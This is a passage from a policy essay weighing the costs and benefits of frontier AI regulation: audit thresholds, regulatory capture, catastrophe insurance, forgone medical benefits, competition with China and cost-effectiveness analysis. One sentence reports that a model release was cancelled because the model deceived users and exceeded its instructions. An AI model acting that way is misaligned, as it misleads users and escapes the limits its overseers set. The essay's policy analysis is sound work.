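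Specific tests are open to the opposite complaint, that the line is arbitrary. The aviation ceiling is based on the assumption that an airliner has about 100 dangerous faults, and 80 or 150 might have been equally defensible. A precise line can still be fair if it lies within a reasonable range and everyone knows it in advance. Like computation thresholds, the tests would need regular revision.

### Capture by large firms

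Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, argues that the proposed rules would put auditors with close ties to Anthropic in charge of its competitors. It also repeats a complaint that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A lower threshold could cover smaller developers. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies.

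Critics who want stricter rules also worry about regulatory capture. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that companies might continue dangerous work with official approval, because regulators do not know how to judge what a model might do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi said that companies could easily game risk reports and that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its own decisions.

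These are good reasons to distrust a system in which developers choose and pay their own auditors. An agency could instead collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign the evaluators itself and bar them for several years from taking jobs at the companies they inspect. Evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's consent, leaving out only genuine secrets. Few people outside the industry understand frontier models well enough to do this work, so some evaluators would still have ties to it, but without a regulator companies would judge themselves.

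Other institutions can provide a check if the agency fails. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability just because it had followed the rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own together. The insurer would lose money if it misjudged the danger, so it would have a reason to inspect the developers carefully. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk. Insurance could be useful for disasters costing a few billion dollars, but no insurer could pay for a loss of $10 trillion.

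Some experts doubt that strict rules would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar questioned 24 American specialists in three rounds for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The specialists rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising measures, and voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks among the most promising. But they answered in early 2025, before the incidents that led AI companies to ask for binding rules.

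### Benefits forgone

The $20 billion benefit in the invented case could come entirely from improved diagnosis that prevents 2,000 deaths a year, valued at the usual $10 million each. Legislators who refuse to put a price on life still have to compare those 2,000 deaths with the deaths from a virus. A 0.2-percentage-point fall in the yearly probability of losing a million people also saves 2,000 lives a year on average, so the break-even point is the same without any money in the calculation.

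Legislators might still give more weight to the virus, because it could cause disorder far beyond the deaths or because its victims never agreed to the risk. If they do, they should say so openly, since the patients did not agree to wait either.

The loss from delaying a model is often smaller than the model's full value. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions, customers could still use the earlier model. The company hoped to train later versions from the same base, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The right measure of the loss is the difference between what people could do with the new model and what they can do with the alternatives.

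### Losing ground to rival countries

Hot Air objects that Amodei's rules would bind only American companies. It says a Chinese model released in November 2026 scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If limits let China overtake the United States, they could make Americans less safe.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he argues depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts, but by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation, whereas clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that racing makes a country safer. Abiri thinks racing gives adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and pushes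 every country towards systems it cannot control.

His evidence on the lead is a good answer to anyone who would give up safety rules for a lasting advantage. His argument about innovation applies less to a law that keeps most customers from using a model at all. Rapid copying also makes a national limit less useful. If a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous model nine months later, the vetted-laboratories law provides nine months of protection at a cost of $15 billion. That might be worthwhile if the government used the time to stockpile vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. After that, the law would cost another $20 billion a year and provide much less protection.

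Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures that slow China down. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and stronger protection against theft of models. He has also called for the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety. If the export controls work, they give the United States more time to be careful, but they may make China less willing to cooperate.

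The objection hardly applies to dependence on AI in public decisions. A country that keeps officials who can decide benefit claims without AI may even withstand a cyberattack better.

### The cheapest way to meet a moral goal

A legislature can adopt a goal on moral grounds and still require an agency to find the cheapest way to meet it. Economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis. Officials compare the costs of measures that achieve the same goal, so they do not need to price the goal itself.

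Suppose a statute declares that people are entitled to a government that humans can run, and requires every public body to be able to work without AI within 30 days. The agency considers three measures, again with invented costs. Officials could recheck every decision, for $6 billion a year. Public bodies could keep enough trained staff and practise switching the software off, for $2 billion. Or each body could write an emergency plan, for $50 million. A trial shows that bodies with only a plan cannot cope after 30 days, while both of the other measures work. The agency should therefore require trained staff and practice, the less expensive of the two measures that work. Keeping the model from the public would cost $20 billion and might not meet the goal, since public bodies could become just as dependent on older models.

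The same method works for the virus. The agency might compare vetted access with a public release that leaves out the model's most dangerous biological knowledge. If independent evaluators find that beginners still cannot make a virus with the reduced model, and the release would cost less than vetted access, at $3 billion a year in lost benefits, the release is the better choice. But the evaluators must be about as confident in the cheaper release as in vetted access. Otherwise the agency would be accepting more danger to save money, which the statute does not authorise.

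Sometimes even the cheapest adequate measure will cost far more than legislators expected. The statute could require the agency to report back if the cost exceeds, say, $50 billion a year. The legislature would then have to vote again on whether to pay for the goal or lower it.
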